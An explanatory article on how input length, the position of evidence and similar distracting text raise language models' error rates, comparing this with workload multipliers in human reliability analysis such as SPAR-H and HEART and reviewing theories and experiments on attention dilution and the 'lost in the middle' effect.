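# How context length and information position affect the reliability of language models

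## Context windows, error rates and the idea of a workload factor

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes an answer piece by piece in response to an input. The input can be a single question, or a question with several hundred pages of contracts, code or medical notes attached. On many tasks, models make more errors as the input gets longer. The error rate also depends on where the needed information appears in the input and how much similar but irrelevant material surrounds it.

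These effects matter most to people who have to state in advance how often a system will fail. Safety engineers have made such estimates for human operators for decades, in a discipline called human reliability analysis. A standard method is to take a baseline error probability, the chance of failure on a task under reference conditions, and multiply it by a number for each circumstance that makes failure more likely, such as haste, poor instructions or a heavy workload. If a long input affected a language model the way these methods assume a heavy workload affects an operator, an analyst could look up the multiplier for a 500-page input. But the effects may be irregular and specific to the model and the task, in which case the multiplier would be wrong by an unknown amount.

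### Tokens, attention and the context window

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark, so the average token is somewhat shorter than an English word. The exact ratio of words to tokens depends on how a developer's software splits the text. The vendor site AI Toolbox gives about 0.555 words per token for Anthropic's recent Claude models, or about 555,000 words per million tokens. Context length is the number of tokens in the input for one answer.

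Most current language models connect the parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. When it processes a token, it assigns a weight to every token up to that point, with higher weights for those it has learned to treat as relevant. The weights add up to one, and the model uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' contents. It repeats this operation many times, in parallel and in successive layers, before it produces the next token. In standard attention, the average covers the whole text so far, so a sentence on page 3 is still directly available when the model reaches page 900. However, that sentence shares the total weight with everything else on those 900 pages, and the mechanism does not guarantee that it gets enough.

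The context window is the largest context length that a model accepts, according to its developer. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, the company's most capable. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens for the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 500,000 for the older Opus 4.8. Those figures apply to customers who chat with the models. Software developers who use Anthropic's programming interface get one million tokens with Opus 4.8, according to the company's technical documentation, so the stated window is partly a product decision.

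Context windows have grown quickly. *The million token models*, a newsletter article, dates the start of the race to 2023, when GPT-4 passed 32,000 tokens. A window of 128,000 tokens was exceptional in early 2024, but by early 2026 several leading models had reached a million. The article lists one million for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and a claimed ten million, or roughly 15,000 pages, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. These figures measure how much text a model accepts, not how often it answers wrongly at that length.

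Developers usually count a model's output towards the context window as well as its input. OpenAI's window for GPT-6 Astra allows up to 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, and Anthropic gives the same output maximum for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning counts towards the window and becomes part of the text the model attends to, so a reasoning model given a short question may end up processing many thousands of tokens that it wrote itself. Context length does not include these tokens when it is measured as input length alone.

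### Length, position and distractors

"Long inputs cause errors" can mean several things, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose a user gives a model a two-page contract and asks for the notice period, which appears in one clause on the first page. That clause is the evidence, meaning the part of the input that contains what the model needs to answer.

The user could add 300 pages of text unrelated to the question, such as a travel guide, after the contract. Text like this, which only makes the input longer, is called filler. If the model then gets the notice period wrong more often, total length is a plausible cause.

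Alternatively, the user could keep all 302 pages and move the contract from the front to the middle. The length and wording stay the same, so any change in the answers comes from the position of the evidence. Researchers call this effect position bias.

Or the user could replace some of the travel guide with earlier drafts of the contract, each with a different notice period. These drafts are distractors, meaning irrelevant material that resembles the evidence or could be mistaken for it. An experimenter can again keep the input length and the position of the true clause fixed, and vary only the number of drafts.

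In ordinary use, the conditions tend to change together. A lawyer who uploads a whole case file instead of one contract makes the input longer, moves the relevant clause away from the start or the end, and adds dozens of similar clauses. If the error rate is higher on the whole file, any of these changes could contribute. The task itself may also have become harder, for instance if the answer now depends on combining several documents. A human reader would find that harder too, so it would be odd to attribute the extra errors to context length.

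The distinction affects what a risk analyst can measure before the model runs. If length itself reduces reliability, the analyst needs only a token count. The position of the evidence is usually unknown in advance, since a user who knew where the clause was would have little need for the model to find it. The number of distractors depends on the question as well as the documents. The earlier drafts are distractors for a question about the notice period but may be evidence for a question about how the negotiations went.

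### How human reliability analysis adjusts an error probability

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), a method from the American nuclear industry, is a simple example of the multiplying approach. The analyst first decides whether the operator's task is mainly diagnosis or action. The baseline error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower the baseline: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor has a few levels, each with a multiplier. A neutral level has a multiplier of 1, and some factors have multipliers below 1 for conditions that help the operator.

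With P₀ for the baseline and m₁ to m₈ for the multipliers, the adjusted error probability P is

P = P₀ × M, where M = m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈.

Take an operator who must diagnose a fault, so that P₀ is 0.01. Stress is high (multiplier 2), the situation is highly complex (5) and the written procedures are poor (5). The product M is 50 and P comes to 0.5. If the operator also has too little training (10), M rises to 500 and P to 5, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction, which analysts apply when three or more factors are unfavourable:

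P = P₀ × M / (P₀ × (M − 1) + 1).

For the first three conditions, the corrected value is 0.5 / 1.49, or about 0.34. With poor training added, it is 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83. It stays below 1 however large M becomes. The correction would hardly matter for a single moderate factor, since M = 2 gives 0.0198 instead of 0.02.

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the method's source documents do not clearly explain where its multipliers came from, and tries to explain their origin. More recently, in *NuHF-Claw*, a paper on digital control rooms, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) judged such static multipliers too simple for the errors that screen-based controls cause. The human reliability methods are therefore useful for showing what a risk analyst wants from a factor, but they set a weaker standard of proof than their simple formula suggests.

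SPAR-H has no separate factor for the amount of information an operator must take in. An analyst would normally put that under stress or complexity. An older method, HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), has a closer analogue to a long context. The British engineer J. C. Williams proposed HEART in 1985. It lists 38 "error-producing conditions", its name for adverse performance-shaping factors. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the whole list. Condition 8 is an overload of channel capacity, particularly when non-redundant information arrives all at once, and its multiplier is 6.

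The multiplier of 6 is a maximum. The analyst estimates what proportion of the full effect applies and scales the multiplier to match. At a proportion of one half, the factor is 1 + 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 3.5. For a routine task with a baseline error probability of 0.02, full overload raises the probability to 0.12 and half overload raises it to 0.07. Aghaei and colleagues regard the proportion as the method's weak point, because it depends on expert judgement and HEART offers little concrete guidance on choosing it.

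The evidence for the multiplier of 6 is hard to assess from outside. For *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) screened about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers that met their criteria, including at least ten participants per condition and usable error data. They revised six multipliers and kept 32, including the one for overload. They kept a multiplier if new studies supported it or if no new information challenged it, and they do not specify in their summary which reason applied to overload. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his company partly funded the work.

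Among the other conditions in HEART, a low signal-to-noise ratio, with a multiplier of 10, resembles the case of many distractors in a language model's input. Bell and Williams added a condition for distraction and task interruption, with an upper limit of 4, but it concerns an operator whose attention is drawn away from the task rather than a misleading paragraph in the input. No condition on the original list concerns the position of the needed line in a document.

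HEART's treatment of sleep loss would carry over well to context length. Bell and Williams propose a multiplier of 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep, compounding, so that 48 hours give 1.44. Analysts can measure sleep loss in hours, but HEART has no such unit for overload. Software can count the tokens in a context exactly, so a context-length factor for language models could be better in this respect than HEART's overload factor.

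### Accuracy drops, error multipliers and odds ratios

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A risk model requires the error probability, which is 1 minus the accuracy. A small change in accuracy can be a large proportional change in the error probability.

Suppose that a model's accuracy on an easy task falls from 99% with a short input to 98% with a long one, and that its accuracy on a hard task falls from 60% to 59%. Both drops are one percentage point, but their error multipliers differ. The error multiplier is the error probability under a given condition, here a long input, divided by the error probability under reference conditions, here a short input. On the easy task, the error probability rises from 1% to 2%, a multiplier of 2. On the hard task, it rises from 40% to 41%, a multiplier of 1.025. A plant that used the model for the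 easy task would have twice as many failures with long inputs, while one that used it for the hard task would have only 2.5% more.

Another measure is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an error under the two conditions. The odds of an error are the probability of an error divided by the probability of a correct answer. When errors are rare, the odds ratio almost equals the error multiplier, but when errors are common, the two can differ widely. In a third case, where accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, the error multiplier is 2 and the odds ratio is 6.

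| Accuracy, short input | Accuracy, long input | Drop in accuracy | Error multiplier | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 1 point | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 60% | 59% | 1 point | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 60% | 20% | 40 points | 2.00 | 6.00 |

The top and bottom rows have the same error multiplier, although most people would say that the model in the top row has slipped a little and the one in the bottom row has collapsed. This is because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. If a model already fails a task 40% of the time, its error multiplier cannot be above 2.5, since 2.5 × 40% is 100%. Tests with hard questions will therefore produce small multipliers, however much the long input worsens the model's performance.

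The odds ratio has no such ceiling. SPAR-H's corrected formula can be rearranged as P / (1 − P) = M × P₀ / (1 − P₀), so the correction multiplies the odds of an error by M, where the simple formula multiplies the probability. An analyst who applies it in effect assumes that a bad condition has a constant odds ratio. With M = 2, a baseline of 1% becomes 1.98%, and a baseline of 40% becomes 57% (the simple formula would give 80%). Anyone who claims that context length has "the same effect" on two tasks has to specify the scale, because an effect that is constant on one scale will generally vary on the others.

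Risk analysts mostly work with low error rates, which are also difficult to compare without large samples. Experimenters estimate an error probability by counting wrong answers over a set of questions. With 100 questions, error rates of 1% and 2% differ by one expected mistake. Even with two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between 10 and 20 errors falls just short of statistical significance at the customary 5% level. A benchmark large enough to establish a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% can easily be far too small to detect a doubling of a 1% error rate.

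### What a context factor would have to satisfy

An analyst would need a table of multipliers to include context length in a formula like SPAR-H's. The multiplier might be 1 for inputs up to 10,000 tokens, 2 up to 100,000 and 5 beyond that (these numbers are invented). The baseline would be the error probability when the input is short and contains only the evidence. The table would give usable numbers only if four conditions held.

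1. Error rises monotonically with length, which means that a longer input never gives a lower error rate. If the rate rose up to 50,000 tokens, fell again at 100,000 and then rose once more, a measurement at two lengths would be no guide to the lengths between them. The requirement applies to the true rate. A measured length curve, which plots a model's score or error rate on one task against context length, will show small reversals from sampling noise alone.

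2. The multiplier is similar across tasks. The purpose of a general factor is that an analyst can take it from tasks somebody has tested and use it on a task nobody has. Bell and Williams make this claim for HEART: because each multiplier draws on many different studies, they argue, users can apply it with confidence to situations that are not specific to one task, context or person. For language models the corresponding claim would be that a length which doubles the errors in finding a clause also roughly doubles the errors in summarising a file or tracing a fault in a program. "Roughly" leaves some room. Risk analysts often work with wide uncertainty bands, and a multiplier that ranged from 2 to 4 across tasks would still be useful to them. One that ranged from 1 to 50 would not.

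3. The multiplier carries over between models and from one version of a model to the next. Human reliability analysis gets this almost for nothing, since operators today have much the same memory and eyesight as operators in 1985, and a multiplier from an old experiment can stay in use for thirty years. Language models change far faster. Anthropic's page on paid plans names twelve Claude models, and a developer can train a new version on longer texts or alter how the model represents positions. If each change moves the length curve, a published multiplier expires with the model that produced it, and the analyst has to measure again.

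4. The factor combines with other factors by multiplication. Suppose that a model errs on 1% of questions in a short and clean input, on 3% when the input is long, and on 2% when a short input contains distractors. The multipliers are 3 and 2, and multiplication predicts 6% for an input that is both long and full of distractors. If the extra errors merely added up, the rate would be 4%. If distractors did most of their harm in long inputs, it might be 15%, and an analyst who multiplied would understate the risk by more than half. The rule is an assumption in the human methods too. Bell and Williams collected evidence on how conditions combine but left it for separate papers. For language models an experimenter can check it directly, by testing all four combinations of short or long input with and without distractors on the same questions.

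## Theories of why length and position matter

An experiment can check these four conditions only for the models, tasks and lengths it includes. An explanation of why long inputs cause errors would let an analyst draw some conclusions about untested cases. Most explanations for the effect of length start from the attention weights, while those for the effect of position start from how a model passes information between tokens or from its training data.

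### Attention dilution

A model derives its attention weights from relevance scores. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each token's score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose that one token holds the evidence, and that its score exceeds those of the n − 1 other tokens, which are all equal, by a margin d. Its weight w is then

w = e^d / (e^d + n − 1).

More tokens make the denominator larger, so the weight falls unless d rises. Researchers call this attention dilution. Solving for the margin gives

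d = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)).

For a weight of 50%, the second term is zero, so the margin must be 6.9 with 1,000 tokens and 11.5 with 100,000. For a weight of 90%, it must be 9.1 and 13.7. In both cases, making the input 100 times longer raises the required margin by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. This increase is modest, but without it the evidence loses most of its weight.

| Margin d | Weight on the evidence, n = 1,000 | Weight on the evidence, n = 100,000 |
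|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.15% |
| 7 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 18% |
| 12 | 99.4% | 62% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 97% |

With a fixed margin d, the ratio of attention weight on the rest of the input to attention weight on the evidence is (n − 1) / e^d, which grows in proportion to length. This ratio is not the odds of an error, because a model runs many attention operations, called heads, in each layer and can answer correctly even when most of them ignore the evidence. If it were, a tenfold longer input would multiply the odds of an error by about ten on every task, much as a bad condition does in SPAR-H's corrected formula.

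Dilution can occur even when the other tokens have unequal scores. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if m other tokens score within Δ of the evidence, the evidence's weight cannot exceed 1 / (1 + m·e^−Δ). If those m tokens make up a constant fraction of the input and Δ stays bounded, the weight tends to zero as the input grows. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves a similar result for a related form of attention whose scores cannot exceed some limit B in size. However, its bound is informative only when the context is much longer than e^(2B) tokens. For B = 5 that is about 22,000 tokens, and for B = 10 it is about 485 million, far beyond any current context window. A proof that attention eventually dilutes therefore does not show that it dilutes at the lengths people use.

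*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured how far the attention score of the evidence exceeds that of other text in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It examined the 1–2% of heads most responsible for locating information. The evidence scored about 7 to 10 above filler, a repeated sentence about grass and sky, but only 2 to 3 above distractors, passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. The average difference between these two margins was 5.83, and e^5.83 is about 340, so one distractor token drew about as much weight as 340 filler tokens. At that ratio, if distractors make up a tenth of the added text, they take about 97% of the weight that the added text receives. Token count alone is therefore a poor measure of dilution, which also depends on what the added text contains.

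Bansal and colleagues argue that reasoning models have the same problem, even though they can work through the input before answering. In a single attention layer, the weight that a newly written token places on the evidence limits how much of the evidence's content that token can carry. Writing more tokens therefore helps only if one of them first places enough weight on the evidence. The team tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on two tasks: finding a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code, and finding one faulty entry in a bank log of up to 500 transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the inputs grew. Written-out reasoning helped with short inputs but hardly at all with the longest. The models were small, and the added code and transactions resembled the evidence, so the tests do not separate the effect of length from that of distractors.

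Increasing the margin in a trained model is harder than the formula suggests. When Gao and colleagues divided all the scores in Llama by 0.9, which raises every margin by 11%, accuracy fell at every proportion of distractors. They attribute this to the model having learned its other parameters with unscaled scores. Bansal and colleagues had more success by briefly training the model on the input at hand, updating only the parameters that compute each token's query, the vector used to score other tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised average performance by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on selected tasks from two long-context benchmarks.

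### The best of many distractors

Dilution concerns the combined weight of everything else in the input. A single distractor can also cause an error if the model takes its answer from the wrong passage. Suppose that each of n distractors has a probability q of outscoring the evidence, independently of the others. The evidence beats all of them with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that the best distractor outscores it is

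P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.001, P is 1% for 10 distractors, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. When P is small, it is close to n × q, so doubling the number of distractors roughly doubles the number of errors. In that range, the number of distractors would be an almost perfect workload factor.

The probability q depends on the margin. If distractor scores follow a normal distribution and the evidence scores four standard deviations above their average, q is about 0.00003. The best distractor then outscores the evidence 3% of the time with 1,000 distractors and 96% of the time with 100,000. To keep P at one half, the evidence must score 3.2 standard deviations above the average in the first case and 4.3 in the second. As with dilution, the required margin grows slowly, but a model whose margin stays fixed still becomes unreliable.

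Real distractors are not independent. Twenty drafts of one contract, for example, share most of their wording, so they tend to outscore the evidence together or not at all, and P is lower than the formula gives. Questions also differ in q. On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, the model fails the hard ones once there are a few distractors but rarely fails the easy ones, so the average curve rises early and then flattens.

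### How the causal mask favours early tokens

Neither formula includes the position of the evidence. Position has an effect through the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could look ahead to it. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), the mask turns a network that links every token to every other into one with only one-way links, which creates a position bias even though the words themselves have none.

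For example, if an input has three tokens and all scores are equal, each token takes a plain average of what it can attend to. In the first layer, token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 averages tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 averages all three, so it consists of one third of each. In the second layer, token 3 averages the three results of the first layer. Token 1 contributed to all three results, token 2 to two, and token 3 only to its own, so the shares of the original tokens in token 3 are now 61%, 28% and 11%. After a third layer, they are 79%, 18% and 4%.

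Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this continues regardless of the text. In a network made only of attention layers with bounded parameters, the first token's share approaches 100% for every token in the input as layers are added. The proof relies on the attention formula never giving a weight of exactly zero, so no layer fully cuts the links back to the start. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it.

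### How residual connections and position encoding favour recent tokens

Deployed models do not show this collapse onto the first token, partly because they have residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's result to the token's previous representation instead of replacing that representation, so each token keeps some of its own content from layer to layer. This matters most for the last token of the input, because the model predicts the next token from its representation. In the example, suppose each layer takes half from attention and half from the previous representation.

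| Shares in the last token's representation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers, attention only | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers, with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Three layers, with residual connections | 45% | 25% | 30% |

The middle token now has the smallest share, although it differs from the others here only in position. As layers are added with these proportions, the last token's share falls, reaching 9% after six layers, and the first token eventually dominates here too.

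Position encoding is the second source of preference for recent text. Without it, attention scores reflect word order only through the mask, so developers add a signal for position. A common method, rotary position encoding (RoPE), splits the lists of numbers that determine a score into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. For neighbouring tokens, the rotations almost match and the pairs' contributions to the score add up. Because the pairs rotate at different speeds, their contributions tend to cancel for distant tokens. Another method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. With either method, evidence far from the question starts with a smaller margin d.

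Wu and colleagues describe the outcome as a trade-off, in which position encoding favours recent tokens within each layer and the mask builds up the influence of early tokens across layers. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found what looks like the opposite. In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the preference for recent positions grew from layer to layer, while the preference for early ones was slight and faded. The pattern was almost identical across eight texts and a scrambled one. But they measured how much the prediction depended on each position's representation at a given layer, and by the later layers those representations already contain information from earlier tokens. In the last layer, only the final position can affect the prediction. The measurements therefore don't show which of the original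 tokens had the most influence. Most of the measurements also used windows of only ten words.

### Attention sinks

In many heads of a trained model, the first token or first few tokens receive most of the attention weight even though they carry little meaning. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. One common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is available to every later one. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the mask, because the first token is the only one that all others can attend to. They cite experiments in which sinks became weaker after researchers replaced the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, with one that can produce exact zeros.

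Attention sinks contribute to recall. In *Lost in the Middle*, which calls the effect "an emergent property from information retrieval demands", Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) disrupted sinks in small models that they had trained to recall lists. They targeted layers in which the first token received over 80% of the attention on average. The models became worse at recalling whole lists, especially the first item, but their recall of the last few items barely changed. Disrupting attention at other positions impaired recall only near those positions.

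### Two accounts of lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that language models use evidence best when it is at the start or end of the input and worst when it is in between. This pattern, called "lost in the middle", forms a U on a plot of accuracy against position. Theories differ on whether the U comes from a model's design or from what it learns.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives it from the design. An untrained model has random parameters, so its scores are close to equal on average and each token takes roughly a plain average, as in the three-token example. Chowdhury solved this case exactly for long inputs. With H layers of attention alone, the influence of a token at relative position x, where 0 is the start of the input and 1 the end, has the density

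(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For three layers, this gives an influence of 10.6 at 1% of the way through the input and 0.24 at the midpoint. Residual connections add a separate spike of influence at the last token. The derivation omits the parts of the model that process each token on its own.

Chowdhury then tested the formula on an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. He measured each token's influence by how much small changes to it affected the final output. The ranking of positions by influence matched the formula with a correlation of 0.99, and switching off RoPE barely changed it. Untrained GPT-2 models showed the same U-shaped curve. Over 200 texts, the U was deeper in the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B than in the untrained one. The ratio of the highest to the lowest influence was about 100 before training and about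 1,000 after.

The right-hand arm of this U is a weaker result than the left. In the formula it is a single token, which in practice is more likely to be the end of the question than part of the evidence. In the trained model the preference covered the last 10–15% of the input, and Chowdhury attributes this widening to training. He also states that his measure of influence does not measure retrieval accuracy, and he does not rule out that training could overcome the bias.

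Salvatore and colleagues produced the U-shaped accuracy curve through training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model from scratch on 100,000 lists of 64 nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the first task recalled nearly everything, usually starting from the beginning, while models trained on the second favoured the end. When the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks, their accuracy formed a U. Llama's accuracy stayed almost perfect, and only its order of recall changed. On a fill-in-the-blanks task closer to ordinary training, Llama's accuracy also formed a U, but a much shallower one than GPT-2's.

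Under this theory, the U is an adaptation to text that sometimes requires the whole input and sometimes only the latest part. Model design also matters. After whole-list training, an older type of network that also reads from left to right showed a bias toward early items, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. The experiments show that mixed demands are enough to produce a U on short lists, but not that the mixture in ordinary training text produces it in large models.

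The whole-list training result is the strongest evidence for choosing between the two accounts. GPT-2 has a causal mask and residual connections, and Chowdhury found the U-shaped pattern in untrained GPT-2 models. Yet after training on a task that required every position equally, GPT-2 recalled items from all positions almost perfectly. An uneven starting point evidently does not determine the trained model's accuracy, at least for lists of 64 items.

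Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, also argue from the transformer's design, but they use residual connection strengths measured in each layer of trained models. They proved, under assumptions that the models they tested nearly satisfy, that the mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards recent ones. They compared the predicted profiles with measured influence in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters on three collections of text, mostly with inputs of 256 tokens. The average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means that all influence is at the wrong end of the text, compared with 0.62 for a version of the theory without residual connections. When they strengthened or weakened attention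 inside six models, the biases towards early and recent tokens changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

Chowdhury considers it partly circular to explain a built-in bias with values measured after training. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply, in effect, that his formula is a special case with equal scores and constant residual strength, and that it produces a falling curve with a spike at the end instead of the broad U found in real models. Both objections are fair, but the results are compatible because the design produces an initial U and training reshapes it. Neither paper connects influence to wrong answers, a connection that risk analysts need and that Herasimchyk and colleagues leave to future research.

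### Training length

A model must train on long inputs to learn the margins they require. By the dilution formula, a token needs a margin of 9.0 to receive a weight of one half among 8,000 tokens, and 11.8 among 128,000. Training on 8,000-token texts does little to produce the extra 2.8. Developers have often blamed disappointing results on a shortage of naturally long, high-quality documents.

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested how longer training inputs affect language models when long documents are plentiful. They trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, each at least 65,536 tokens long, and varied only how much text the model received at a time. Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice knowledge questions peaked at about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192.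 Beyond those lengths, performance got worse at every model size, even though the longer inputs used more computation.

These tests used short inputs, so they do not show that training for longer contexts makes models worse at long inputs. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model stores less knowledge in its parameters when it can look up the information in its input. In a second experiment that supports this, they fine-tuned (trained further) Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions accompanied by eight documents. When more of the documents came from the question's subject, the models later did better with helpful documents but worse with misleading ones or none. Training for long contexts could therefore make a model better at using evidence but also easier to mislead with distractors.

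### What the theories predict

| Theory | Effect of a longer input | Pattern across positions | Can training remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | Weight on the evidence falls steadily if the margin stays fixed | None | Yes, if the margin grows with the logarithm of length |
| Best of many distractors | Errors rise with the number of distractors; filler has little effect | None | In part, by making distractors less likely to win |
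| Causal mask and residual connections | Depends on where the added text goes | U-shaped influence | Standard training does not remove the uneven influence; its effect on accuracy is open |
| Mixed recall demands | No direct prediction | Early, late or U-shaped, depending on the training tasks | Yes, by changing the tasks |
| Shortage of long training texts | Errors rise past the lengths common in training | None | In part, possibly at a cost to stored knowledge |

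Dilution and the best-of-n formula come closest to a workload factor, since both give a smooth curve that only rises. But each requires a number the analyst does not have: the margin d for dilution, and the probability q for the best-of-n formula. In Llama, the margin was 7 to 10 against one kind of text and 2 to 3 against another. Because the margin appears in an exponent, this difference has a large effect, and a multiplier based on length alone would have to average over it.

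Under the theories based on the mask, longer inputs are not necessarily worse, because the same number of added tokens can raise or lower the influence of the evidence, depending on whether they come after or before it. Suppose a contract is in the middle of a 300-page file, and the user appends other documents until the file has 3,000 pages. The contract is now one twentieth of the way in, where early text has an advantage. In Chowdhury's formula for three layers of attention, a page of the contract has about 0.08% of the total influence in the short file and 0.15% in the long one. The share peaks when the file has around 1,100 pages and then declines. If the user had put the extra documents in front of the contract, its share would have fallen from the first added page. The formula treats the layers as plain averages, which is a crude approximation of a deployed model.

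## Experiments that lengthen the input while the task stays the same

Any added text takes some attention away from the evidence under the dilution theory, whereas filler should do almost no harm under the best-of-n formula. Experimenters can test these predictions by taking a short problem that a model usually solves, adding filler until the input is thousands of tokens long, and asking the question again. The evidence, question and correct answer do not change, so each problem serves as its own control.

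Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg introduced this design in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024). Their dataset, FLenQA, has three true-or-false reasoning tasks with 100 base problems each. They made sure models solved most of the problems in short form, then padded them to lengths of 250 to 3,000 tokens, varying the kind of padding and whether the key facts were close together or spread out. The models reasoned noticeably worse at lengths far below their context windows. However, a model could fail the longer versions either because it did not find the facts or because it found them and reasoned badly.

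### Checking that the model can find the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these two causes. They split each problem into evidence and question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by the investor Paul Graham. They used four tasks:

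- VarSum gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems. Here the evidence included worked reasoning steps as well as the problem.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions with four options.
- HumanEval consists of 164 short programming tasks.

The team tested two small open models this way, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. In a separate run, they told each model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler. Yet its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%, which multiplied its error rate by 1.7 (an odds ratio of 2.7).

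Du and colleagues report that performance fell by 13.9% to 85%. Their tables show that these figures are percentage points and that the range omits some smaller losses. On GSM8K, for instance, Llama lost 5.4 points with 7,500 tokens of filler and 12.3 points with 30,000. The 85-point loss occurred on VarSum, where Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 11% and its errors became 22 times as frequent.

The phrase "perfect retrieval" describes some of these cases better than others. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Mistral still recited 99% of the VarSum problems exactly, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%. On MMLU, its recitation score fell by 28.9 points and its accuracy by only 20.3, so a failure to find the evidence could account for much of the drop in accuracy.

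The recitation test also doesn't show whether the model used the evidence to answer, only that it could access the evidence when told to copy it. On MMLU, the model had to answer with only the option number, so it had to draw on evidence 30,000 tokens back without first repeating it. A model that can copy a passage on request may still make too little use of it when answering directly.

### Whitespace, masking and evidence beside the question

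Three variants of the experiment narrow down the cause. In the first, the team replaced the essays with whitespace. In the second, they masked the filler, so the model could not attend to it but the evidence stayed just as far from the question. In the third, they put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens of filler.

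| Model and task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked filler between | Whitespace in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
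| Mistral, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little. The team ran each experiment once, and Mistral's GSM8K accuracy with no filler ranges from 64.2% to 70.6% across the four experiments.

Whitespace did less harm than the essays in every row, and it has no content that could mislead a model, so some of the loss with essays probably came from their content. Whitespace tokens still receive attention weight, though, so dilution could have caused the other losses. Masking rules this out because the model can attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, and only the distance between them differs. Llama and Mistral still lost 8 to 50 points. When the whitespace came before both the evidence and the question, that distance was the same as in the short version, and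 the evidence was near the end of the input, a position that models usually handle well. The losses were generally smaller but still ranged from 7 to 20 points.

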